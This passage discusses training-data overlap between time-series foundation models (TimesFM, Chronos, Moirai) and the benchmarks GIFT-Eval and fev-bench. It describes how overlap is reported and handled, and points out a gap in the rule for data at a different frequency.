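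Some benchmark test data have leaked into the training data of pretrained models. Aksu and colleagues acknowledge that the training data for the public versions of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai overlap partly with GIFT-Eval. They provide a separate training collection without this overlap, which they used to retrain Moirai. In fev-bench, developers must report any overlap, which ranges from none for Chronos-2 to 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0. Shchur and colleagues replace the affected scores with those of an older model that had no overlap. When they left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks that overlapped with any other model's training data, the ranking of the remaining models didn't change.

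The rule handles reported overlap well, but it covers only data at the same frequency. A model trained on quarterly averages of a monthly series would be treated as having no overlap with the monthly version, even though its training data showed roughly how the series developed during the test period. ARIMA, ETS and VAR can't gain from this when a benchmark fits them only to data from before each forecast date.
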